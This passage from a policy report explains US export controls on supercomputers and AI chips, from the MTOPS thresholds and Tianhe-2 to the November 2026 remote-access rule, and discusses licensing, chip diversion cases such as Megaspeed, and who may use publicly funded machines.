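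| 3 | China, India, Russia, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons users, above 7,000 for all others |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Nearly all |

The government chose 7,000 MTOPS because it expected computers of that speed to be widely available within two years. It saw a significant number of strategic uses for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. It therefore tried to control only what foreign buyers could not easily get elsewhere, so the threshold rose as commercial chips improved. In 2002 the administration raised it to 190,000 MTOPS, almost a thousand times the 1991 threshold.

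Officials sometimes raised the limits too early. The 2002 increase relied on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips would soon be common. Auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found that only one of ten companies they surveyed had such a server, according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*. The auditors called the decision "analytically weak".

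Two years earlier, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had judged the whole system ineffective. One of its appendices covers computers that users link into clusters. A Russian case shows why clusters mattered. In 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that a nuclear weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, had bought several American computers without an export licence. The seller, Silicon Graphics, said it had believed they were for environmental science. Press reports put their speed at about 4,500 MTOPS. Johnston cites a GAO finding that the laboratory could reach 9,000 MTOPS, or possibly 14,000, by connecting them.

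The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance in its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new formula counts 64-bit arithmetic and gives vector processors, the type used in classic Cray supercomputers, three times the weight of ordinary ones. It ranked machines more realistically, but regulators still had to choose a control threshold and keep raising it.

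### Tianhe-2, TaihuLight and the Entity List

At first, China's state supercomputers relied heavily on American chips. In June 2013 Tianhe-2, which the National University of Defense Technology had built with 80,000 Intel processors, became the world's fastest computer, reaching 33.9 petaflops (quadrillion calculations a second) on the standard test. Its owners planned to upgrade it with newer Intel chips, but in August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply them, and then refused to grant one. The refusal became public in April 2015.

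The department had already added the university and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to its Entity List in February 2015. Nobody may supply controlled goods to the foreign organisations on this list without a licence. The department said it listed them because it believed Tianhe-2 and the older Tianhe-1A were used for "nuclear explosive activities".

In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with 93 petaflops. It used 40,960 Chinese-designed processors and no American ones. Tianhe-2's upgrade took longer. By 2018 the university had replaced the machine's Intel accelerator chips with its own Matrix-2000, and the machine reached 61.4 petaflops. It still used its existing Intel general-purpose processors.

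The United States extended the listings to the companies and institutes behind such machines. In June 2019 it added five organisations, including the supercomputer maker Sugon and a military-owned computing institute in Wuxi. In April 2021 it added the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers. One of the three, Phytium, designed its chips in China but still relied on TSMC's factories in Taiwan to make them.

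A government can get around a list of named organisations by opening a new centre or buying through another company. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security added an end-use control on supercomputers. Exporters needed a licence for many chips and computers, including some they could otherwise sell to China freely, if they knew the items would go into a Chinese supercomputer. The bureau extended the control to other arms-embargoed countries a year later.

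The legal definition of a supercomputer is a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres), which is room for 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. Without the volume limit, the definition could cover computers scattered across a large site. TaihuLight, with a peak of 125 petaflops, meets the definition, while the original Tianhe-2, with 55, would not have.

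The legal definition of a supercomputer also covers AI clusters. An H100 has a peak of about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so 1,500 of them are enough to qualify. Isambard-AI's peak speed is more than three times the threshold.

### Did refusals speed up domestic machines?

American industry has long argued that refusing exports creates competitors. An official at the US Chamber of Commerce called the failed Bangalore sale "a horror story", and Cray's trade director told Auerbach that the government had in effect created competition for the company. Supporters of the controls argued that India's need to build a supercomputer showed it could not buy an equivalent elsewhere, so the refusal had cost American firms no sales to foreign rivals. According to Johnston, they also claimed that the delay postponed covert work on nuclear weapons.

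The dates count against the simplest form of the industry's argument. India set up C-DAC five years before the Bangalore deal collapsed in 1992, and a former C-DAC scientist told Martin and Raghuram that two other Indian laboratories had been developing computers since about 1986. The collapse could not have started these projects, although American reluctance to sell was already plain when they began and may well have encouraged them.

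TaihuLight is a similar case. It debuted less than two years after the notice to Intel, but designing a new processor and building a machine around 40,960 of them takes years. A predecessor, Sunway BlueLight, had been running in Jinan since 2011 on about 8,700 earlier chips from the same family. The refusal probably had more effect on Tianhe-2, whose owners had planned to buy Intel's accelerators and had to use their own instead. This put a domestic chip in a leading machine, but about two years after they had hoped to finish the upgrade.

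Refusals therefore seem to have given existing projects money and customers with no alternative more often than they created new projects. The evidence that refusals delayed weapons is even weaker. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 without a Cray, and tested again in May 1998. By then the institute in Bangalore had its American supercomputer anyway, shipped by Digital Equipment Corporation in 1996, US officials told The Washington Post (*Made in America*, 1998).

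### What conditions on use achieved

A safeguards plan was an alternative to refusing an export, and there is some evidence that the plan for the Cray in New Delhi worked. In 1992, Indian newspapers complained that the weather centre had turned away engineers who wanted to use the computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray officials, who had a sale to defend, cited these reports to Auerbach as proof that the safeguards were effective. The reports are still fairly persuasive, because the Indian press was protesting against the restrictions. Martin and Raghuram write that the computer remained under direct American security until 1994, so India seems to have accepted more supervision than the 1986 settlement had suggested.

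Such close supervision suited a few large, expensive machines that needed constant help from their maker. In 1985 there were only 109 American-made supercomputers in the world outside the Defense Department. As computers became smaller and more common, the government relied more on exporters to judge their own customers. By 1997 China had 47 American-made supercomputers, and William Schneider, a former senior official, told the Senate that the United States had abandoned the checks on users in China that were routine in the 1980s.

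American officials still made some visits after delivery, but GAO's *Export Controls* found in 1998 that these confirmed where a computer was, not how its owner used it. GAO also recommended studying whether makers could physically modify computers for tier 3 countries to stop buyers from upgrading them beyond the permitted speed. According to GAO, the Commerce and Defense departments never examined that option.

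Some buyers would not allow proper checks. In October 1995, experts from five American agencies voted against selling a Cray to Israel because it was going to a secret site where nobody could verify its use. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reported that Israel eventually got the computer.

Remote use was hard to secure from the start. When American officials drafted security guidelines for domestic supercomputers in 1985, NSF accepted all of them except the measures for remote terminals, because there were too many terminals to secure. The 1996 conditions generally banned terminals outside the computer centre, and the later standard plan allowed remote access only with American permission.

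In August 2026, American regulations still required a safeguards plan for exports of high-performance computers, according to the copy on CustomsMobile. The operator of a modern public machine could keep logs and vet users much as the weather centre in New Delhi did. But researchers now reach these machines over a network and run their own code, so a rule requiring staff to certify each program before a full-scale run would be very hard to apply.

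## What must a government clear before it can import chips for a public system?

Whether a government needs an American licence to import advanced AI chips depends mainly on where it will install them. As of December 2026, Britain, Japan, India and European Union members can buy chips for a public machine without a country-based licence. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates need one. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have needed one since 19 November 2026, three days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the new rule public.

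A large public supercomputer can take two years to plan and build, so export rules may change between the budget and the delivery. Since late 2024, the United States has announced a worldwide system of caps on chip exports, abandoned it, and then required licences for exports to five more countries.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups.

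Organisations based in the United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could import as many chips as they liked. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau remained under a near-ban. All other countries, including Brazil, India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, had a national cap on imports.

The cap was 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap, and refuse them afterwards. A single recipient could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the cap.

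Suppose Portugal, which was in the capped group, had wanted a copy of Isambard-AI, with 5,448 chips of the H100's class. At about 15,800 TPP each, they come to

5,448 × 15,800 ≈ 86 million TPP.

Portugal's order would have been 3.2 times the yearly limit for small orders, so it would have needed a licence. BIS would probably have granted one, because the order was only 11 per cent of the national cap. Portugal could also have avoided the licence by spreading the order over four calendar years, though the first chips would have been old by the time the last ones arrived. Britain had no such limit, so the University of Bristol could have bought the same machine in one order.

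Larger projects would have had more trouble. A machine the size of JUPITER would have taken up almost half of a country's cap, which public laboratories would have shared with local companies. One of the European Union's planned AI gigafactories, with 100,000 chips, would have needed twice the cap if it used H100s, and more with newer chips. According to a White House fact sheet of January 2025, a government could double its cap to about 100,000 advanced chips by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls and technology security. A gigafactory of H100s would have used all of the doubled cap. The operator could instead seek "validated end user" status, which had a separate limit of about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027.

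The rule also divided the European Union, placing ten members, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, in the favoured group and the other 17 under caps. EuroHPC buys machines jointly with national governments, and six of the 13 AI Factories it had selected by March 2025 were in capped countries: Austria, Bulgaria, Greece, Luxembourg, Poland and Slovenia. The European Commission objected on the day the United States announced the rule, arguing that the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

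Nobody ever had to comply with the caps, because BIS, by then under President Trump, announced two days before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster cites protests from industry and from American partners and allies as background to the decision. BIS said at the time that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

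The formal rescission came only in November 2026, so for 18 months the caps remained in the regulations but had no effect. According to Morrison Foerster, this left companies unsure whether older BIS guidance restated in the rule had also lapsed.

### Where a licence is needed now

The November 2026 rule removed the worldwide licence requirement and restored the older one, which covers arms-embargoed countries and Country Groups D:1 and D:4. The United States restricts D:1 countries, such as Vietnam, on national security grounds, and D:4 countries, which include the Gulf states, over missile technology. The rule also extends the requirement to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

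For the five added countries, the licence requirement does not apply to chips going to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and someone reports the transaction to BIS. This exclusion does not cover American companies in the Gulf.

| Location of the machine | Licence for a state-owned machine? | Licence for an American company's data centre? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, EU members, India, Japan | No | No |
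| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes | No, if the reports are filed |
| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Vietnam | Yes | Yes |

The table covers only licences that depend on the country. A buyer in Britain or India still has to check that no party to the sale is on the Entity List and that the machine will not supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China, which the other half of the November rule restricts.

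Usually the seller applies for the licence, so the official's main job is to give the seller evidence of who will own and run the machine, where it will be and what it will be used for. BIS can consult the departments of Defense, State and Energy. A standing executive order gives the agencies 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant. A government that needs a machine by a fixed date should therefore agree in the contract on who bears the cost of a late or refused licence.

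The requirement also covers transfers within each of the five countries. A Malaysian university that buys servers from a local reseller may therefore need a licence even though the chips are already in Malaysia. The same applies if one public body hands its machine to another.

Chips that were already on their way when the rule took effect have a conditional 30-day grace period. The rule took effect on publication, and a 90-day period applies to only some of those affected, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster identifies these as data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Some early news reports mistakenly gave buyers 90 days.

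The list of five countries could grow. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Secretary of Commerce can add a country after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The bureau also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

### Public machines in Brazil and Singapore

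Chips for a state-owned machine in Brazil need a US export licence, while chips for an American company's data centre there do not. Queiroz (2026) notes in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that the US rule does not distinguish between public and private buyers in Brazil.

The project most likely to test this is a supercomputer for Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC), on which the science ministry plans to spend about R$1 billion. It is part of a national AI plan that the government launched in 2024, and is meant to make Brazil less dependent on foreign computing and give it one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. According to Queiroz, the performance requirements could call for thousands of AI chips. The rule does not stop the project, and whether it needs a licence will depend on the chips the laboratory chooses. But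 almost any chip suitable for training large models is above the control threshold, so Brazil could set aside the money, choose a supplier and still have to wait for American approval.

Singapore's national supercomputing centre runs ASPIRE 2A+, a machine with 320 H100s, and in 2024 the government set aside up to S$500 million for AI computing. The 320 chips come to about 5 million TPP. Singapore could have imported five such machines a year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, which was meant for universities and research bodies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the November 2026 rule contains no similar exception for the five countries, so a modest research cluster seems to need a licence, as does a commercial data centre with 50,000 chips.

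This gives governments a reason to rent. If an American cloud company owns the chips and sells time on them to Brazilian researchers, the chips can enter Brazil without a licence, but the Brazilian state gives up the control over users that ownership would give it. Buying from an American manufacturer such as HPE would not remove the need for a licence, because the exclusion depends on who receives the chips. The American company also could not import the machine and then hand it to the state, since that would be a transfer within the country. A machine that an American company owned but leased entirely to the state would be harder to classify, and a careful government would ask BIS before signing.

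Local cloud companies, which many public programmes pay for computing time, have the same disadvantage. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes the result as a "two-tier operating environment" in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google escape the licensing that applies to local companies. In Brazil, Queiroz notes, a domestic company could receive national tax incentives for building a data centre and still face more obstacles than an American competitor. The exclusion does have a price for American companies: Queiroz reports that they must give monthly details of the equipment, its computing power and the recipients. (Morrison Foerster assign the reporting to whoever exports or transfers the chips.)

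The governments have responded cautiously. Garekar reports that two Singaporean ministries said in a joint statement that they were in contact with the American authorities and were "exploring how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the effects, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). Thailand's vice-minister for commerce told CNBC that the country was prepared and would look more closely at data centres. Brazil's government was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

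None of these governments publicly asked for separate treatment of public research machines in those first responses. They can still do so in comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) until 19 January 2027. But they may need to persuade the Treasury Department and the National Security Council more than BIS, because the rule was "written by and at the direction of" those two bodies, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

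### Why these five countries?

The official reason for the requirement is the risk of diversion, in which controlled chips pass to a user or country they were not licensed for. BIS calls this risk in the five countries "higher-than-normal" in one part of the rule and "unacceptable" in another. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS issued the requirement without the usual public notice and comment, citing a 2018 export control law.

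Public evidence supports the concern in parts of South-East Asia. At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation over Nvidia chips. Ang reports that they found unused server racks with the graphics processors missing, which suggests that the processors had never been installed there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it was checking with customs whether imported chips had left the country, and whether this was legal. Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations over server purchases.

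A licence requirement could plausibly help in such cases. Before November, a company in one of these countries could buy large numbers of advanced chips without the American government reviewing the sale first, which left officials to find any chips that later disappeared. BIS can now ask about the owner and the site before shipment, and refuse a licence if the answers are poor.

The case for applying the rule to Brazil is much weaker. Queiroz found that the rule identifies no Brazilian company involved in diversion and presents no evidence of a particular case in the country. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) makes the same complaint and suggests that the most likely explanation is a large data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, in the north-east, which TikTok plans to use.

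If the newsletter is right, the American concern in Brazil may be that a Chinese-owned company would use the chips there, rather than that someone would smuggle them out. The remote access half of the rule already covers Chinese customers, but it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping sites and social media. TikTok depends on one. The exemption does not appear to extend to the licence for Brazil, so the new requirement would let American officials review chips for such a system if a Brazilian company were buying them. This account of the American motive is an inference, since BIS has not given a reason specific to Brazil.

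The exclusion for American companies is also open to question, because an American headquarters does not guarantee that chips stay where they should. It makes some sense to trust American buyers more, since the United States can punish a company at home far more easily than a foreign one. But Garekar reports that Singapore's investigation includes Super Micro, an American server supplier also under scrutiny in the United States. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that American investigators gave it little help despite repeated requests.

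A national supercomputer is probably one of the safer destinations for exported chips. It stays in a known building, a public body is accountable for it, and hundreds of researchers would notice if it stopped working. State ownership doesn't guarantee safe use, as American experts recognised in 1995 when they opposed supplying a Cray to a secret Israeli site. Still, BIS could reasonably offer a faster procedure for public research machines whose operators accept inspections. Without one, the rule is broader than its stated purpose requires.

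### The trusted data centre route

Validated end user status is the closest thing to such a procedure. An organisation applies once, and after approval its suppliers can ship specified goods to specified sites without a licence for each order. The United States created the scheme in 2007 for trusted civilian buyers in China and later extended it to India. In October 2024 BIS opened a version for data centres.

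An applicant must describe its ownership, customers, physical and network security, and ties to arms-embargoed countries. It must also accept inspections by American officials and report how it uses the chips. A committee of several departments, chaired by Commerce, must decide each application unanimously. For a public supercomputing centre, these terms partly resemble the safeguards plans of the 1980s, but they apply to an organisation and its sites instead of a single computer.

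This would suit an operator that adds chips every few months, such as a national cloud. A laboratory that replaces one machine every five or six years would gain less, because a single licence could cover its whole purchase with less paperwork.

The status is also easy to lose, because the committee can revoke it by majority vote. In August 2025 BIS announced that in 120 days it would withdraw the status from factories in China owned by Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers that had relied on it to import American equipment. If BIS withdrew the status from a public computing centre, the chips already installed would keep working, but every later delivery would need a licence.

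The AI Diffusion Rule split the data centre scheme into two statuses. "Universal" status let companies from favoured countries build in most of the world, but they could place no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing in any one capped country. "National" status covered one country at a time. The November 2026 rule rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule and also amends the regulations on validated end users. An official should confirm with BIS which version of the scheme is open, and to whom, before planning a purchase around it.

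### Terms for state-backed buyers in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have obtained large numbers of chips through negotiations between governments. Their main buyers are Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to the ruling family. Both companies build data centres for commercial customers as well as for national AI programmes.

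G42 began changing its business well before it received the chips. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under an agreement that included security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a partnership on AI. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to align their national security rules more closely with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. They also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. This last promise makes investment in the United States a condition of a licence, though such investment has little to do with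 where the chips in Abu Dhabi end up. Few governments buying a research machine could afford it.

American companies received licences before G42 did. Microsoft said that in September 2025 it obtained permission to ship the Emirates chips with the combined computing power of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. In November the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips. That is at least 80,000 H100-equivalents per company by Epoch AI's conversion, or about 15 times the size of Isambard-AI. The department said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not specify them in the announcement.

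Brazil and Singapore could try to negotiate similar terms, and Singapore's talk of "trusted access" suggests it may. But their position differs from that of the Gulf states, which had needed licences since 2023 and were bargaining for more chips than before, with very large investments to offer. The five newly listed countries are trying to recover access they had until November.

### Proposals for checking where chips are

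Someone has to visit a building in Indonesia to discover that a rack is empty and its chips are missing. Several American proposals would use the chips themselves to help verify their location.

The usual way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within five milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer by fibre. Slow networks can make a chip appear further away than it is, but not closer. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to steal the secret key and answer from a computer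 near the server.

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export, starting six months after the bill became law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user. The bill lapses if it has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended in July 2025 that the government explore location checks. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule lists customer checks, licences and reports, but no location check.

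In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built, on its own initiative, optional software that lets data centre operators monitor their chips. The software can estimate a chip's location from delays in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. A smuggler would not install it, but it could help a public laboratory show American officials where its machine is.

Some governments would dislike having a location check in a machine they bought for independence. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip for the Chinese market, citing the American proposals. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or remote off switches. A location check does not need an off switch, and it would reveal little about a supercomputer whose address is already public. It also would not reveal who was using the machine over a network, so an official who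 could prove where every chip was would still have to answer for the users.

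## Who may use a publicly funded machine under export and research security rules?

Most public compute programmes choose users by where they work. For machines outside the United States, the American export rule of November 2026 adds a test based on where the user's organisation, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. An operator now needs a licence to give companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP of advanced chips (about 760 H100s). A Chinese doctoral student at a British university can still run jobs on Isambard-AI. It is less clear whether a Chinese university counts towards the limit.

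### Why using a chip from abroad was not an export

A researcher in Shanghai can log in to a computer in Malaysia, run a program and receive the results while the chips stay there. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that export law did not cover the supply of computing capacity through a grid or cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS also took the view that a foreigner could run software on an American server without any export taking place, provided the user could not download it or obtain its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

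The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted ownership of data centres abroad before it restricted rental. It has required a licence for Chinese-owned data centres in other countries since November 2023, and on 31 May 2026 it reminded exporters that this requirement was still in force (BIS, 2026). A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to build its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent one built by a Malaysian company.

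A narrow exception covered the most dangerous uses. In May 2025 BIS warned that a sale to a cloud company could need a licence if the seller knew the chips would train models for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in an arms-embargoed country. Ordinary commercial training remained outside the controls. Under the January 2026 policy on sales to China, a Chinese buyer of H200s had to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, but a cloud company in Malaysia had no such general duty.

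### What the November 2026 rule controls

The new section of the regulations, § 744.24, controls the supply of advanced chips and later changes in how their owner uses them. It does not treat logging in as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere abroad will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP, directly or through a reseller, to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking.

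The control also covers data centres that already have their chips. If one starts to serve such companies above the threshold, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence. This applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export, as Morrison Foerster explain. A manufacturer also cannot avoid the control by building the chips into a larger foreign product, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply.

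Data centres that already served these companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The 90-day deadline is tight, since the government can take that long to decide an application. BIS has promised to review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

Chinese companies may use any amount of computing for commercial recommender systems, which the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts because it does not think these systems pose the same threat. Its summary of the rule mentions no equivalent exemption for open academic research. Free time on a public supercomputer seems to count in the same way as a commercial rental.

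Section 744.24 does not seem to cover machines in the United States. Chips that stay there are not exported, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country. The rule therefore matters more for Isambard-AI or JUPITER than for the Energy Department's Solstice, even though Solstice will be far larger.

### The threshold on a machine like Isambard-AI

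As a share of a machine with 5,448 chips of the H100's class, the threshold of 760 H100s comes to

760 ÷ 5,448 ≈ 14 per cent.

The same amount is about 3 per cent of JUPITER. Under Epoch AI's conversion, it equals only 300 to 330 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which fit in four or five of the company's standard 72-chip racks.

A company could do a lot of work without crossing this line. A training run the size of DeepSeek V3's would take about five months on 760 chips. A company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected suppliers. The rule partly deals with this by counting "linked data centres" together, which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole. EuroHPC is building a common platform for access to its supercomputers. A shared login probably wouldn't link the machines in this sense, but software that automatically moved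 jobs between them might.

The rule's summary does not address how the threshold applies when users take turns on a shared machine, as researchers typically do on public supercomputers. The threshold is set in TPP, which measures how fast chips can work, not how much computing they do. Read literally, it would cover a team that used 2,000 chips for one hour but not a team that used 700 chips all year, although the second team would do thousands of times as much computing. BIS might have meant a continuing supply, since it refers to "significant volumes" of compute, but an operator would be unwise to assume so.

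It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. The summary refers to "companies", and the background section to "an entity". Morrison Foerster advise data centre owners with several sites to consider separating computing for Chinese and other covered customers from the rest. This would make most sense if BIS counts these customers together. They also list the threshold and the method of adding up as points for industry to raise with BIS.

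### Do universities and individual researchers count?

The published explanation does not make clear whether universities and state institutes count as users under § 744.24. The summary refers only to "companies", which would not ordinarily include a public university. But the background section uses "entity", which normally would. It also calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing licence requirement, which covers "entities" with headquarters in the same countries. I think the broader reading is more likely. It also fits the rule's purpose better, since a state laboratory can do military work as easily as a company. A careful operator would count universities as users until BIS clarifies this.

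The control depends on where an organisation is headquartered, so a foreign researcher's nationality should not by itself trigger it. A Chinese citizen employed by the University of Bristol uses Isambard-AI as a member of a British institution. A visiting scholar still paid by a Chinese institute is a harder case, because the control covers computing provided "to or for" an organisation. If the scholar is running the institute's project, the institute is arguably the real user.

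Other American rules do depend on nationality. Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign citizen can count as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. Ordinary use of a supercomputer rarely raises this issue, because running a job on a chip doesn't normally reveal how to design or make the chip, but access to controlled software or another project's files might.

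The Entity List names many Chinese universities, but it restricts supplying them with goods, software and technology, and remote computing did not count as any of these. A Bureau of Industry and Security rule would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones it until 10 January 2027. An operator that checks only names against the list could therefore miss a Chinese-owned user that § 744.24 covers, whether or not the user's parent is listed.

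### Megaspeed and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS published the rule during a scandal over Megaspeed. Cherney reported for Reuters that Senator Tom Cotton had written to the Commerce Department asking it to investigate the company. Cotton's letter cited a New York Times report that Megaspeed had sent Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Johnson mentions reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion.

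The American investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, according to a joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. Police in Singapore had found no offence but were still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List. It also added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba that had business ties to Megaspeed (AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US*, 2026).

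The case combines two kinds of suspected conduct. Moving chips to China without a licence was already illegal, but renting out chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers was generally legal unless the company itself was ultimately Chinese-owned or the work was of a forbidden kind. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes such rentals as the loophole that the new rule closes. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). BIS now asserts that some earlier rental arrangements were unlawful or needed permission at the time, or are at least of doubtful legality. Morrison Foerster call these assertions "contestable".

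Congress has tried to deal with remote access more directly. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control network access to listed items the same way it controls their export. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The House passed the current bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. The bill lapses if it has not become law by 3 January 2027.

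The bill would still matter after the November rule because it would let BIS regulate the remote access service itself, including access from abroad to machines in the United States. BIS can use § 744.24 only where someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, and it has to treat a change of customer as a transfer. Depending on how BIS used the new power, the Energy Department's supercomputers and NAIRR's suppliers could come under export control rules on remote users.

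### Whom public programmes admit

NAIRR is open to researchers and educators at American institutions and has no general bar on foreign citizens who work or study there. The CREATE AI Act, a bill reintroduced in March 2025 to give NAIRR a permanent legal basis, would similarly require users to be in the United States and belong to a university, a non-profit body, a government agency or laboratory, or a small company with federal research funding.

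The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource likewise serves applicants based in the country. EuroHPC's founding regulation reserves the European Union's share of computing time for users who live, work or have an establishment in a member state or in a country associated with certain EU programmes. For a company, a European office therefore matters more than the nationality of its staff.

The US Department of Energy has traditionally been more open to foreign researchers. INCITE, its main competition for time on its largest open-science machines, accepts proposals from abroad and judges them mainly on scientific merit. But the laboratory that runs the machine must approve each foreign citizen before giving them an account, even for remote use.

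| Programme | Where applicants must be | Foreign citizens |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | At an American institution | Eligible through their institution |
| AI Research Resource, United Kingdom | In the United Kingdom | Eligible through their organisation |
| EuroHPC, European Union | In the EU or an associated country | Eligible on the same terms as residents |
| INCITE, US Department of Energy | Anywhere | Eligible if the laboratory approves the person |

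These tests differ from the one in § 744.24. A start-up in Bristol with an entirely British staff and a parent company in Shenzhen could meet a requirement to be in the United Kingdom. But if it obtained 1,000 chips on Isambard-AI, the university would need an American licence, even if nobody in China logged in. A Chinese citizen at a British-owned start-up could use the same number of chips without a licence under this section.

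Some restrictions based on nationality apply before a researcher asks for computing time. Under Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign students and researchers need a security clearance for certain sensitive subjects before they can get a visa. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt. The scheme screens individual students and researchers, so it provides little information about who owns a company.

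### How operators check their users

For most academic users, the home university does much of the checking. A project leader applies, reviewers assess the science, and the leader then invites other team members. On Isambard-AI, users can sign in with their university account, which confirms that the university recognises them. This check takes little effort and is usually reliable, but it does not show whether someone also has a post at a Chinese military university or is doing another institution's work.

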